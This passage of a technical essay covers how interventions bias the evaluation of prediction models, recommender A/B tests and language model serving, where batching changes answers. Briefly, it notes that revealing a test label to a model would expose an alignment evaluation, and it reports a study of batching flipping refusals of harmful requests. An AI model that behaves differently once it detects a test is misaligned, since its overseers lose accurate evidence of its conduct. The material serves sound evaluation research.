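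For this reason, a shadow deployment doesn't solve the problem when an older model is already in use. In the example, a candidate that flags the same 200 patients will also have a measured precision of 20%. A worse candidate that flags all of them except the 40 patients whom treatment saved will have a measured precision of 25% (40 of 160) and the same sensitivity of 67%, so it will look better. An AI company would face a similar problem if it suspended every account that its misuse detector flagged, because the suspensions would prevent some of the misuse that would have confirmed the flags.

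A model can also do harm while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who would have benefited.

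As an invented example, suppose the two groups are equally large, and that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 40% of those with fast ones survived six months when everyone received radiotherapy. Under the new policy, survival stays at 60% for slow tumours and falls to 20% for fast ones. Overall survival drops from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because more of the patients it predicted would die sooner now die within six months.

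van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a rising AUROC is good news and when it is bad. The answer depends on whether the predicted event is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. They assume a single yes-or-no patient characteristic, so a hospital could not apply their results directly to a complicated model. They also show, in the same setting, that a model is useless for treatment decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after launch. Calibration means that, among patients given a 30% risk, about 30% have the event. If doctors had changed anyone's treatment to good effect, the old predictions for that group should have become wrong.

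Retraining on the new data can make matters worse. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls this naive model replacement. In the earlier example, the deterioration rate among flagged patients has fallen from 40% to 20%. A model fitted to these records would predict a 20% risk for such patients. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and its deterioration rate will return to 40%.

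A model that is retrained repeatedly may eventually settle on stable predictions, but these won't necessarily lead to good treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% if untreated and 10% if fully treated. If the strength of treatment follows the predicted risk, the model may settle on a prediction of 30%, because that prediction leads to a milder treatment that leaves the patient with a 30% risk. The prediction is then accurate, but the patient is undertreated, since full treatment would have lowered the risk to 10%.

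### Keeping some patients unscored

The simplest remedy is to score the model only on patients whom doctors did not treat, since treatment has not altered their outcomes. But the model rated most of these patients low-risk. If doctors treat every flagged patient, precision cannot be calculated because the sample contains no flagged patients.

Statisticians often correct for such imbalances by weighting. If one in four patients of a certain kind went untreated, each untreated patient counts four times. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that this fails when a rule assigns treatment to everyone above a threshold, because that leaves no untreated patients above the threshold to weight.

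Feng and colleagues show that untreated patients can be enough to detect a decline in calibration if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. In symbols, Y(0) ⊥ A | f(X), where Y(0) is the outcome without treatment, A is the decision to treat and f(X) is the predicted risk. This is unlikely if doctors notice signs of risk that the model's prediction doesn't reflect. Say 100 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and doctors treat the 50 who look sickest, including 30 of the 40 who would deteriorate without treatment. Only 10 of the 50 untreated patients deteriorate, so the model appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two.

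The second condition allows this kind of selection as long as the distortion stays constant. The hospital then doesn't know the true risk, but a change in the measured risk still indicates a real change. The condition would fail if doctors gradually came to trust the model more, because they would start treating patients they used to leave alone. Clinicians' responses to the sepsis system's alerts did depend on their earlier experience with it.

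Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a more reliable remedy with greater drawbacks. The hospital chooses some patients at random and gives their doctors no risk score. These patients' outcomes show what happens under ordinary care, and the hospital uses them to update the model. It can't substitute patients who had a score but received no treatment, because the score influenced who went untreated.

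One of their examples is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure. Aspirin lowers the risk but carries a slight risk of its own, so doctors use a score to decide who should take it. Women in the holdout set would still get the best care available without the score, but some who needed aspirin would probably not receive it.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, holding out 100 would lead to about four deteriorations that treatment could have prevented, and the hospital would learn little. The model would have flagged about 20 of the 100, so the estimate of its precision would be 40%, give or take 21 percentage points. Holding out 1,000 would narrow the margin to about seven points but lead to about 40 preventable deteriorations.

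Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend this by arguing that the alternatives are worse overall. A holdout set confines the harm to a few people, while an outdated or badly retrained score misleads the doctors of everyone else. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm from a well-chosen holdout need grow only as N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so a population eight times as large would suffer only four times the harm. The argument is strongest for a large population whose risks are changing. However, the patients in the holdout set bear the harm while later patients get most of the benefit, and it would be hard to defend withholding a sepsis alert that is known to save lives.

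A hospital can also use the holdout set to measure whether the model helps. Corbin and colleagues built their software so that it can show or withhold predictions at random. In the example, 10% of patients would deteriorate without the model's help and 6% with it. By the formula used earlier for canaries, about 720 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. About 29 patients in the group without predictions would deteriorate unnecessarily. The hospital could then show the predictions to everyone, but it would need a new holdout set the next time it updated the model.

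## Recommender experiments in which both versions learn from the same data

A/B tests on websites, like hospital trials that withhold a model's predictions for randomly chosen patients, depend on one group not affecting the other. Tests of recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or advertisements that each user sees, often violate this condition because the systems keep retraining on clicks from both groups during the test. Each version then learns partly from what the other one showed.

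### The no-interference assumption

An A/B test assumes that one user's outcome does not depend on which version other users get. This no-interference assumption is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) repeats an old agricultural example in which rain washes fertiliser from one plot onto the next. If the second plot was meant to stay unfertilised, its crops grow better too, and the comparison understates the fertiliser's effect.

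In symbols, let zᵢ be 1 if user i gets the new version and 0 if user i gets the old one, and let **z** be the list of all N users' assignments. Yᵢ(**z**) is the potential outcome, meaning what user i would do under that list. The assumption is that only the user's own entry matters:

Yᵢ(**z**) = Yᵢ(zᵢ)

The team wants to know what would change if it moved everyone from the old version to the new one:

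τ = (1/N) Σᵢ [Yᵢ(1, …, 1) − Yᵢ(0, …, 0)]

No test can put everyone on both versions at once. But if the assumption holds, users in each group behave as they would if everyone had that group's version, so the difference between the two groups' averages is an unbiased estimate of τ.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, extend the notation to a recommender that retrains. They write the outcome at time t as Yᵢₜ(zᵢ, dₜ), where dₜ is the training data available by then, which depends on everyone's assignment. The true effect compares Yᵢₜ(1, dₜ(**1**)) with Yᵢₜ(0, dₜ(**0**)), where **1** and **0** mean that all users get the new or the old version. In the test, both versions run on dₜ(**z**), a mixture that neither would have if it served everyone. Brennan and colleagues call the resulting error symbiosis bias, and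 a larger test doesn't remove it.

Freezing the models may not be enough either. Jeunen points out that two frozen models still affect each other if they use shared features that keep updating, such as numerical summaries of each video based on clicks from users of both versions.

### How a real benefit disappears

Suppose users of a video site click on 10% of the old version's recommendations. The site adds a batch of new videos, some of them very good. The old version recommends a video only after many people have clicked on it, so it would never find the good ones if it served everyone. The new version can identify them from their descriptions, and users click on 12% of its recommendations, so its true benefit is two percentage points.

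In the A/B test, both versions retrain every week on the pooled logs. The old version now has data on the new videos and starts to recommend them. Say that each retraining closes half of the remaining gap:

| Week | New version | Old version in the test | Measured benefit | True benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 2 points | 2 points |
| 2 | 12% | 11% | 1 point | 2 points |
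| 3 | 12% | 11.5% | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 12% | 11.75% | 0.25 points | 2 points |

Over the four weeks, the measured benefit averages 0.94 points, less than half the true benefit. The team could easily conclude that users liked the new version only while it was a novelty.

The test can also pick the wrong winner. Suppose the new version can't judge videos from their descriptions, so it finds good ones by using a tenth of its recommendations to show random uploads. Users click on only 2% of those and 12% of the rest, so its overall rate is 11% (0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 2%), a point higher than the old version gets on its own. But in the test, the old version learns from the shared data which videos are good, without having to recommend random uploads itself. By week 3 its rate reaches 11.5%, and the new version looks half a point worse.

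### When the bias runs the other way

The same process can make a bad change look good. If the old version explores and the new one avoids losing clicks by not exploring, the new version will do well in the test, then get worse once it serves everyone and the old version is no longer finding new videos for it.

Brennan and colleagues give a formula for the direction. Suppose one user's data improve the recommendations for similar users by γ₁ if the new version collected them and by γ₀ if the old version did, whichever version then uses them. With half the users on each version,

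bias = w(γ₀ − γ₁)

where w measures how strongly an average user's recommendations depend on other users' data. The test understates the new version's benefit if the new version collects the more useful data, and overstates it if the old version does.

A team mostly wants to know which version is better, so it can tolerate an error in the size of the effect if the sign is right. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) identifies when the sign stays correct for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among a set of items and learn from the results. The test still favours the better algorithm on average if the other is worse because it explores too much, but favours the worse one if its fault is exploring too little.

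The extreme case is a greedy algorithm, which always picks the item with the best record so far. On its own, it may settle permanently on a mediocre item, so its expected losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its total expected losses stay below a constant. The true gap between the two algorithms grows like T, but the measured gap grows only like log T and wrongly favors the greedy algorithm.

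Jeunen found the same reversal in a simulation with 11 items, whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. The greedy methods did very well with pooled data, but Thompson sampling, which tries each item roughly in proportion to its estimated chance of being the best, performed best with separate data. A method that explores at random a fixed share of the time moved from last place with pooled data to second with separate data.

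Li and colleagues propose a check that uses the gradual increases in traffic most companies already make. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more traffic, that version is probably the worse one. In the video example, the click rate would fall towards 10% as the old version's share of traffic grew. But the check compares different periods, so a seasonal fall in clicks might also cause a false alarm.

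### Evidence from a live service

Most of the evidence on symbiosis bias comes from theory and simulation. Brennan and colleagues also analysed a test on a large recommender system in which the new version promoted recently published content. The test assigned whole countries to one version or the other. Users in the control countries also began to engage more with recent content, and the increase was larger in countries whose users had tastes similar to those of users in treated countries. Among the treated countries, there was almost no such relationship.

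That pattern would be expected if data from the treated countries were changing recommendations in the others. But it is a correlation between countries, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge is not rigorous proof, and it doesn't show how far the bias moved the test's main result. In their simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, the rate at which users took up an algorithm's recommendations was exaggerated nearly tenfold in the worst cases. The simulation used four simple algorithms in a very small community, so it is a poor guide to the size of the error on a real platform.

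### What it costs to keep the versions apart

The obvious remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. Each model then has less to learn from, and a new version with 5% of the traffic has very little. In the simplified model above, splitting the data evenly only halves the bias, because each version still lacks half of the data it would have after launch. A company can make the shortage equal for both versions by comparing two groups of the same size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis. It must also store and train a separate copy of every learning component for each version, which becomes expensive when many tests run at once.

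Experimenters can also randomise groups of similar users, such as countries, instead of individuals. The bias then comes only from links between groups. If a fifth of the links, by strength, run between groups, about a fifth of the bias remains. Neither model loses data, but the test is less precise because fifty countries provide far less independent evidence than millions of separate users. A stricter design also divides the items, so that each group of users sees only half of the catalogue. This design reduced the bias most in the main results of Brennan and colleagues' simulation, but it gives users less to choose from and puts a version that needs a large catalogue at a disadvantage.

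A switchback test moves all users back and forth between the versions. It avoids interference at any one moment, but users may buy a product under the new version that the old version recommended, and every user is exposed to the new version.

Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, keeps all the data but weights them. An extra model estimates, from a record's features X, the probability that the record came from the new version's group. If p is the share of users in that group, the weights are:

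- in the new version's training: P(new | X) / p
- in the old version's training: (1 − P(new | X)) / (1 − p)

With an even split, a record with an estimated 80% chance of having come from the new version gets a weight of 1.6 in the new version's training and 0.4 in the old version's. A click on a video that only the new version would recommend gets a weight near 0 in the old version's training, so the old version can't learn to recommend the video from it. Where the two versions behave alike, every record has a weight of 1 and both models use all the data.

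Si simulated a video site that tested two ways of balancing how long people watch against how often they finish videos. Si ran each test 100 times, with 1.28 million users per run. The table gives the results for viewing time with an even split. The last column comes from a separate set of A/A tests, about 5% of which should have shown a difference.

| Training during the test | Bias | Spread between repeated tests (standard deviation) | False alarms with identical versions |
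| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| Separate data | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Weighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

Training each version only on its own users' data removed most of the bias but made the results erratic. Models trained on different users differ by chance, and the usual significance test counts that difference as an effect because it treats users as independent. The test's estimate of the uncertainty was 0.008, but the actual spread was 0.042. With only 20% of users on the new version, the typical error from bias and spread combined was 0.056 with separate data, barely below the 0.057 with pooled data. The small training set also made the new version's recommendations about 0.5% worse by the site's own score, so separating the data would leave those users worse off.

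Weighting did much better, even though the extra model predicted which group a record came from only slightly better than chance. But for another outcome, the share of short videos, it produced false alarms in 45% of the tests with identical versions. It also requires training two full models, and Brennan and colleagues doubt that companies can easily estimate the probabilities in practice.

A cruder alternative is to discard the most misleading records. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) does this for an advertising company whose models choose an advertisement and bid for the space to show it. The new version trains on one of the old version's records only if it would have ranked the same advertisement highly and bid nearly as much. In simulation, a strict filter that kept about 22% of the old version's records came closer to a reference model trained without interference than either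 pooling or full separation did.

Oh and colleagues then ran a live test. Cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 20.02 with a filter on bids alone, 10.74 with separate data and 9.73 with pooled data. The filter's result was closest to the reference, but the comparison lasted three days and covered one advertiser, and the uncertainty interval for the reference ran from 13 to 32. The poor result for separate data may reflect a lack of data or chance. To build the reference, the company had to give one model all the traffic for two days, so the researchers limited the experiment to a small part of the business.

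### When both versions spend the same budget

Versions that never share training data can still interfere with each other by competing for a limited stock or budget. Suppose an advertiser on LinkedIn has a budget of $100 a day and already spends all of it under the old version. In an A/B test of a new version that matches advertisements to users better, the advertiser might spend $60 on users with the new version and $40 on the others, so the new version appears to raise revenue by half. But if LinkedIn gave the new version to everyone, the advertiser would still spend $100.

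Here the old group loses what the new group gains, so the test exaggerates the benefit, whereas shared discoveries usually hide it. Both effects could occur in the same test, and a team couldn't assume they cancel out.

*Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (Liu, Mao and Kang, 2020) describes LinkedIn's solution. The company randomly splits its users into two groups and splits each advertiser's budget in the same proportions. Every advertising campaign becomes two smaller ones, each bidding only for users in its own group and tracking its own spending. In the example, each version has $50 to spend and spends all of it, so the test correctly shows no gain in revenue.

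Liu and colleagues report that ordinary tests, which leave the budgets shared, typically overestimated effects by one to two times. The budget-split design was also far more sensitive than two alternatives. When it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect, tests that randomised whole campaigns had a 5% chance in one marketplace and 12% in another. Switchback tests had about a 5% chance in both, no better than their false-alarm rate. LinkedIn has many more users than campaigns, and splitting the budgets lets it randomise users without interference from shared budgets.

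The design assumes that a market with half the users and half the money behaves like the full one. That is reasonable with millions of users but less so for a small test group, whose campaigns may have too little money to bid normally. As of 2020, LinkedIn had not yet worked out how to run several of these tests at once.

### Language models that learn from users

Symbiosis bias can occur only if the versions, or the features they use, update during the test, and many language models don't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, says that most providers other than Cursor train on fixed data sets and release a new model every few months. Meta trained three chatbot versions before testing them, so one version's users could not improve another version during the test. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the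 versions differed only in how strongly their training had rewarded replies likely to receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. These reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and 28% with the aggressive one.

One version may still influence the next generation of models through the logs. Meta trained its predictor of Love reactions on a million examples of production traffic, and OpenAI used user feedback as a training signal for GPT-4o. If such logs include an A/B test, a later model learns from the replies of both versions, including the one that lost the test.

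Cursor, which makes a code editor, is much closer to the recommender case. It retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release an update and collect data for the next one. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can update its coding agent, Composer, every five hours.

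Cursor has a reason to keep the versions' data separate. It trains with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely and works best on actions taken by the model being trained. But separation would bring back the shortage of data. The method needs large batches because user feedback is noisy, and a version with 5% of the traffic would take twenty times as long to collect a batch as one serving everyone. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, but Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the versions in the test shared data.

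Users can also carry information between versions. A programmer with the new model may show a colleague on the old one a prompt that works well. *When Both Sides Adapt* leaves this interference out of its calculations but gives an example of how users' learning can mislead a test even when they don't talk to each other. Two models write routine emails equally reliably, but one often writes excellent ones, so its users trust it with harder messages. It handles those better than the other model would but still fails fairly often, so its overall success rate is 81%, against 87% for the worse model, whose users mostly stick to easy requests. A team that reported results separately for easy and hard requests would see the mistake.

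### Test prompts in the training logs

Tests can also contaminate the data that later models learn from. If a tester sends benchmark questions to a live service and the provider trains on its logs, the next model may have seen the questions before its own test. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, call this indirect data leaking. They examined 212 papers that evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on conversations from the ChatGPT website but not on requests through its API, the interface for programmers. Researchers had used the website for 90 of the papers, exposing about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks.

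These numbers measure exposure and do not show that OpenAI trained on the examples. When a paper did not specify how much of a data set it used, Balloccu and colleagues generally assumed all of it. A provider that wanted to remove such material would still find it difficult, because testers often reword the questions or surround them with instructions. Some of the papers even included the correct answers in their prompts.

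A company's own tests could do a different kind of damage by entering the training data. In a simplified version of Tab's training, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75 and a rejected one earns −0.25. An automated speed test that requested 10,000 suggestions and accepted none would look like 10,000 rejections, and training on them would push the model to suggest less to real users. The company can prevent this by labelling test requests and excluding them from training. For an alignment evaluation, the label has to stay in the logging software, because including it in the model's input would reveal the test.

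## How server load changes a language model's answers

In the recommender tests, users affected each other through data that the models later trained on. Requests that share a batch on a language model's server can affect each other within a fraction of a second, without any training. Sharing a batch changes the arithmetic that produces each answer, so the same prompt can get a different answer when more people are using the service. One user's text does not leak into another's answer.

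### From a busier server to a different word

Chips store numbers with limited precision and round as they add, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000. The other two 4s are lost in the same way, and the total is 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,012. BF16, a number format commonly used for language models, keeps only two or three significant digits, although chips often carry more while adding.

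The order of addition depends on the batch size. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a chip that has two processors. When the batch holds one request, the chip splits that request's four numbers between the processors so that neither sits idle. Each processor adds a pair, and the chip then combines the two results. When the batch holds four requests, each processor can take whole requests and add each request's numbers from left to right. The request in the example above would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

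A language model scores every possible next token by doing a huge number of such sums. With random sampling switched off, the software picks the token with the highest score, so a rounding difference changes the choice only if the top two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run of the same prompt, "have" came first by 46.65% to 46.64%.

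Each token a model generates depends on the tokens before it, so one changed word can alter everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to a small model one at a time, then sent them again at six per second so that they shared batches. The two answers to a request usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs then diverged again almost immediately.

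*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that engineers were mostly wrong to blame a model's varying answers on chance in parallel hardware. In that explanation, a version of which appears in Yuan and colleagues' paper, many processors add to one shared total in an unpredictable order, because the fastest adds first. Generating text normally involves no additions of that kind, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip gives exactly the same result every time. But multiplying only the first row of a matrix gives a different result from multiplying the whole matrix and reading off its first row.

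A server that received the same set of requests would therefore repeat its output exactly. Its answers look random to each user because no user controls what the others send.

Answers can also vary without a change in load. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that a model using a standard attention routine on Nvidia's H100 chip gave different answers to the same prompt even when the server handled one request at a time. At the 280th token, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest possible step between BF16 numbers of that size, and the model chose a different word. Switching off the routine removed the variation.

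### One prompt, 1,000 times

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling switched off. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later, since 992 answers still matched at that point.

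After the company changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. This property is called batch invariance. In Zhao and colleagues' notation, F with a subscript n is the calculation for a batch of n requests, X and X′ are two batches, and xᵢ and x′ⱼ are single requests in them. The calculation is batch-invariant if

xᵢ = x′ⱼ implies Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ

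for all batch sizes n and m and all positions i and j.

Thinking Machines Lab had to rewrite three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention, in which the model uses the earlier text, was the hardest. Ordinary software divides that text into as many equal parts as it needs to keep the chip busy, so it might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The new version fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

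Batch-invariant software is slower because it adds numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. Splitting a sum keeps processors busy when a batch is small but only adds work when it is large, so no single order suits both. In the company's test, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the normal software and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports that a similar mode in SGLang, a popular serving program, took 34% longer on average. It recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

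*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that these routines can still give different results on different types of chip. A company that tests on one type and serves users on another would need a further fix.

### What one repeatable request costs the others

All the requests in a batch normally go through the same routines, so one user's need for repeatable output can slow everyone else. Gond and colleagues measured this with SGLang. Ten ordinary requests produced a total of 845 tokens a second, and adding an eleventh raised the total to 931. When the eleventh needed repeatable output, the total fell to 415, which gave each user about 38 tokens a second instead of 85.

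Under heavier traffic, the slower routines also lengthen the queue. At 12 requests per second, the median response took 2.15 seconds in SGLang's normal mode and 4.64 seconds in its repeatable mode. At 18 requests per second, the medians rose to 2.84 and 10.6 seconds.

LLM-42 avoids most of this by checking the output after generating it. The server generates every answer with its normal fast routines. For a request that needs repeatable output, it holds back the new tokens and periodically recalculates a window of them, always in a batch of the same shape. If the two versions match, it releases the tokens. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recalculated token, discards the tokens after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results, because small errors in them could change a later token even if all the tokens so far match.

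In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, only 2% below the normal mode. The prototype briefly pauses all requests during each check, so other users' requests are also delayed.

LLM-42's performance is less clear when every request needs repeatable output. In Gond and colleagues' tests of total throughput under that condition, it beat SGLang's repeatable mode on all but one workload. Zhao and colleagues, who built a rival system, found LLM-42 slower than batch-invariant routines. In their tests on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, LLM-42 had to discard 18% of its tokens with one small model and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Gond and colleagues reported only 0.3% on the same collection with another small model.

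Steady batches probably explain some of the gap, because all the requests in that test were waiting at the start. When requests arrived over time, Gond and colleagues usually had to redo more than 6%.

### Keeping the shape fixed

Zhao and colleagues built their system, CoRun, on the observation that most fast routines are already repeatable when the batch size stays the same. Moving a request within the batch doesn't change its result. This property, called position invariance, is weaker than batch invariance, but it lets a server keep its fast routines if it controls the batch size.

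CoRun reads each prompt alone, so other users' prompts can't affect the calculation. It then writes answers in batches that always have 256 places, and fills any empty places with dummy tokens. It replaces or restricts the few routines that also depend on a request's position in the batch. If random sampling is on, it ties the random numbers to the request, so the request gets the same ones wherever it is in the batch.

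Zhao and colleagues timed one step of writing, in which each of 32 requests receives one token:

| Method | Time per step | Tokens per second for each request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal routines | 19.4 ms | 52 |
| Batch-invariant routines | 88.4 ms | 11 |
| CoRun | 32.6 ms | 31 |

CoRun's main weakness is the time it spends reading prompts, which the last column leaves out. It reads them one by one, so a short question behind a long document has to wait. When 256 requests arrived at once in one test, CoRun spent the first 30 seconds reading prompts and wrote nothing. Dummy tokens also waste a lot of computation when few people are using the service. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant routines once the batch had more than 64 places. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend CoRun for large evaluations and for training, where hundreds of requests are usually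 waiting.

The evidence that CoRun's output repeats is a small test and a proof that relies on stated assumptions about the routines. The test ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then together, and all the answers matched. These answers were at most eight tokens long, whereas the Feynman answers didn't diverge until the 103rd token. However, the test required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly too, which would reveal many differences too small to change a word.

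BlockLock protects chosen requests while still letting the server read their prompts in the same batch as others. It gives each protected request a row of fixed width, so the lengths of the other prompts don't matter. In Qi and colleagues' tests, this took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. But the batch must contain the same number of requests in each run being compared, which is awkward for a live service whose traffic rises and falls.

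### Checking the whole engine

Load changes more than batch size. A busy server may process a long prompt in smaller pieces. It may also recalculate results after running out of memory, or reuse results stored for an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore define repeatable output for the whole serving program. Two requests with the same model, settings, prompt and random seed must produce scores that are identical to the last bit at each position that both answers reach.

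They tested the repeatable modes of two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, against this definition. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons of every kind. The table shows how many comparisons matched for Gemma under some of the settings tested.

| Serving program | Different batches | Prompt read in different pieces | Same text read or written | Stored results reused or recalculated |
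| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| vLLM, normal mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant mode (Triton attention) | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, repeatable mode (FlashAttention 3) | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

A mismatch here means that some score differed, though in many cases the words would have stayed the same. One cause was how the attention software handled the layers in Gemma that look back only over recent text. It checked the longest request in the batch to decide whether to enforce that limit, and the decision changed how it divided the work for every request.

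Vosti, a serving program by Qin and colleagues, comes with a two-part proof. The first part, on scheduling and memory, shows that each step keeps every stored result equal to what the program would get by recalculating the text from the beginning. The second part, on arithmetic, shows that the same input goes through the same operations in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The proof relies on the compiler and the chip working as assumed.

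In tests on seven models, all 5,488 comparisons matched. Vosti generated text 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than both programs' normal modes. It also runs only on a single chip and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many large commercial systems for now.

Repeatable output can still be wrong. As Qin and colleagues note, a program that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition. Their proof also would not cover faults outside the serving program, such as the routing errors that affected Claude in 2025.

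### Noise or bias

For an evaluation, it matters whether load scatters the scores or pushes them in one direction. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) separates the two with a standard formula, where S is the score and C is the configuration, which here includes the load:

Var(S) = E[Var(S | C)] + Var(E[S | C])

The first term is the variance between runs under the same conditions, and averaging n independent runs divides it by n. The second comes from differences between conditions, and more runs under the same conditions don't reduce it. Suppose a model averages 60% at night, when the server is quiet, and 62% during the day, when it is busy, with a standard deviation of two points between runs. Averaging sixteen night runs would reduce the standard deviation to half a point, but the result would still be about two points too low for daytime users.

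There is good evidence that batch size and hardware add noise to a model's scores. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model with random sampling off under 12 combinations of batch size, chip type and number of chips. Its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of nine percentage points across the combinations, about the same as if each answer had been marked right or wrong by a coin toss. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was one point.

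Long answers are affected most because they give a near-tie more chances to occur. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.3% of results on school mathematics problems changed between runs, compared with at most 1% on two tests of classifying short texts. These changes partly cancel out in the overall score. One set of instructions scored 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3% in three more runs on the mathematics problems.

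On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, *Dating the Model* (2026) found that accuracy varied by 0.61% of its average across batch sizes from 1 to 128. Changing the date in the model's instructions had a slightly larger effect (0.78%).

Evidence of bias is much weaker. The most relevant work for alignment, *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), tested whether batching affects a model's refusal of harmful requests. In the first experiment, on three small models, automatic scoring flagged changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of capability results. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%.

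In a second experiment, covering 15 models, Kadadekar counted 81 changes from refusing to complying and 159 the other way. The total, 240, measures how much batching disturbs individual answers, while the difference, 78, measures its net effect on the overall score. The square of the difference divided by the total is about 25, whereas if batching only added noise, this value would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time.

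The evidence for a bias towards refusal is weaker than it looks, because the calculation treats the changes as independent, although they come from only 15 models, and the experiment relied on automatic scoring that Kadadekar had already found unreliable. The net shift was also only 78 of about 127,000 records. In a third experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes went towards unsafe answers. That experiment showed no overall effect, but it could have detected only a shift of about five percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in just 22% of cases.

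Kadadekar also reran 55 suspicious cases. With vLLM's normal routines, 22 results changed again, and with batch-invariant routines none did. So rounding probably caused those changes, at least in these small models.

Even 0.16% would be 160 cases per 100,000, far more than the 10 per 100,000 used earlier as an example of rare misbehaviour. But many of Kadadekar's prompts were designed to test refusals, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. A team worried about bias can test for it by running the same prompts at low and high load and comparing b with c.

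### When to repeat a test, and when to demand the same answer

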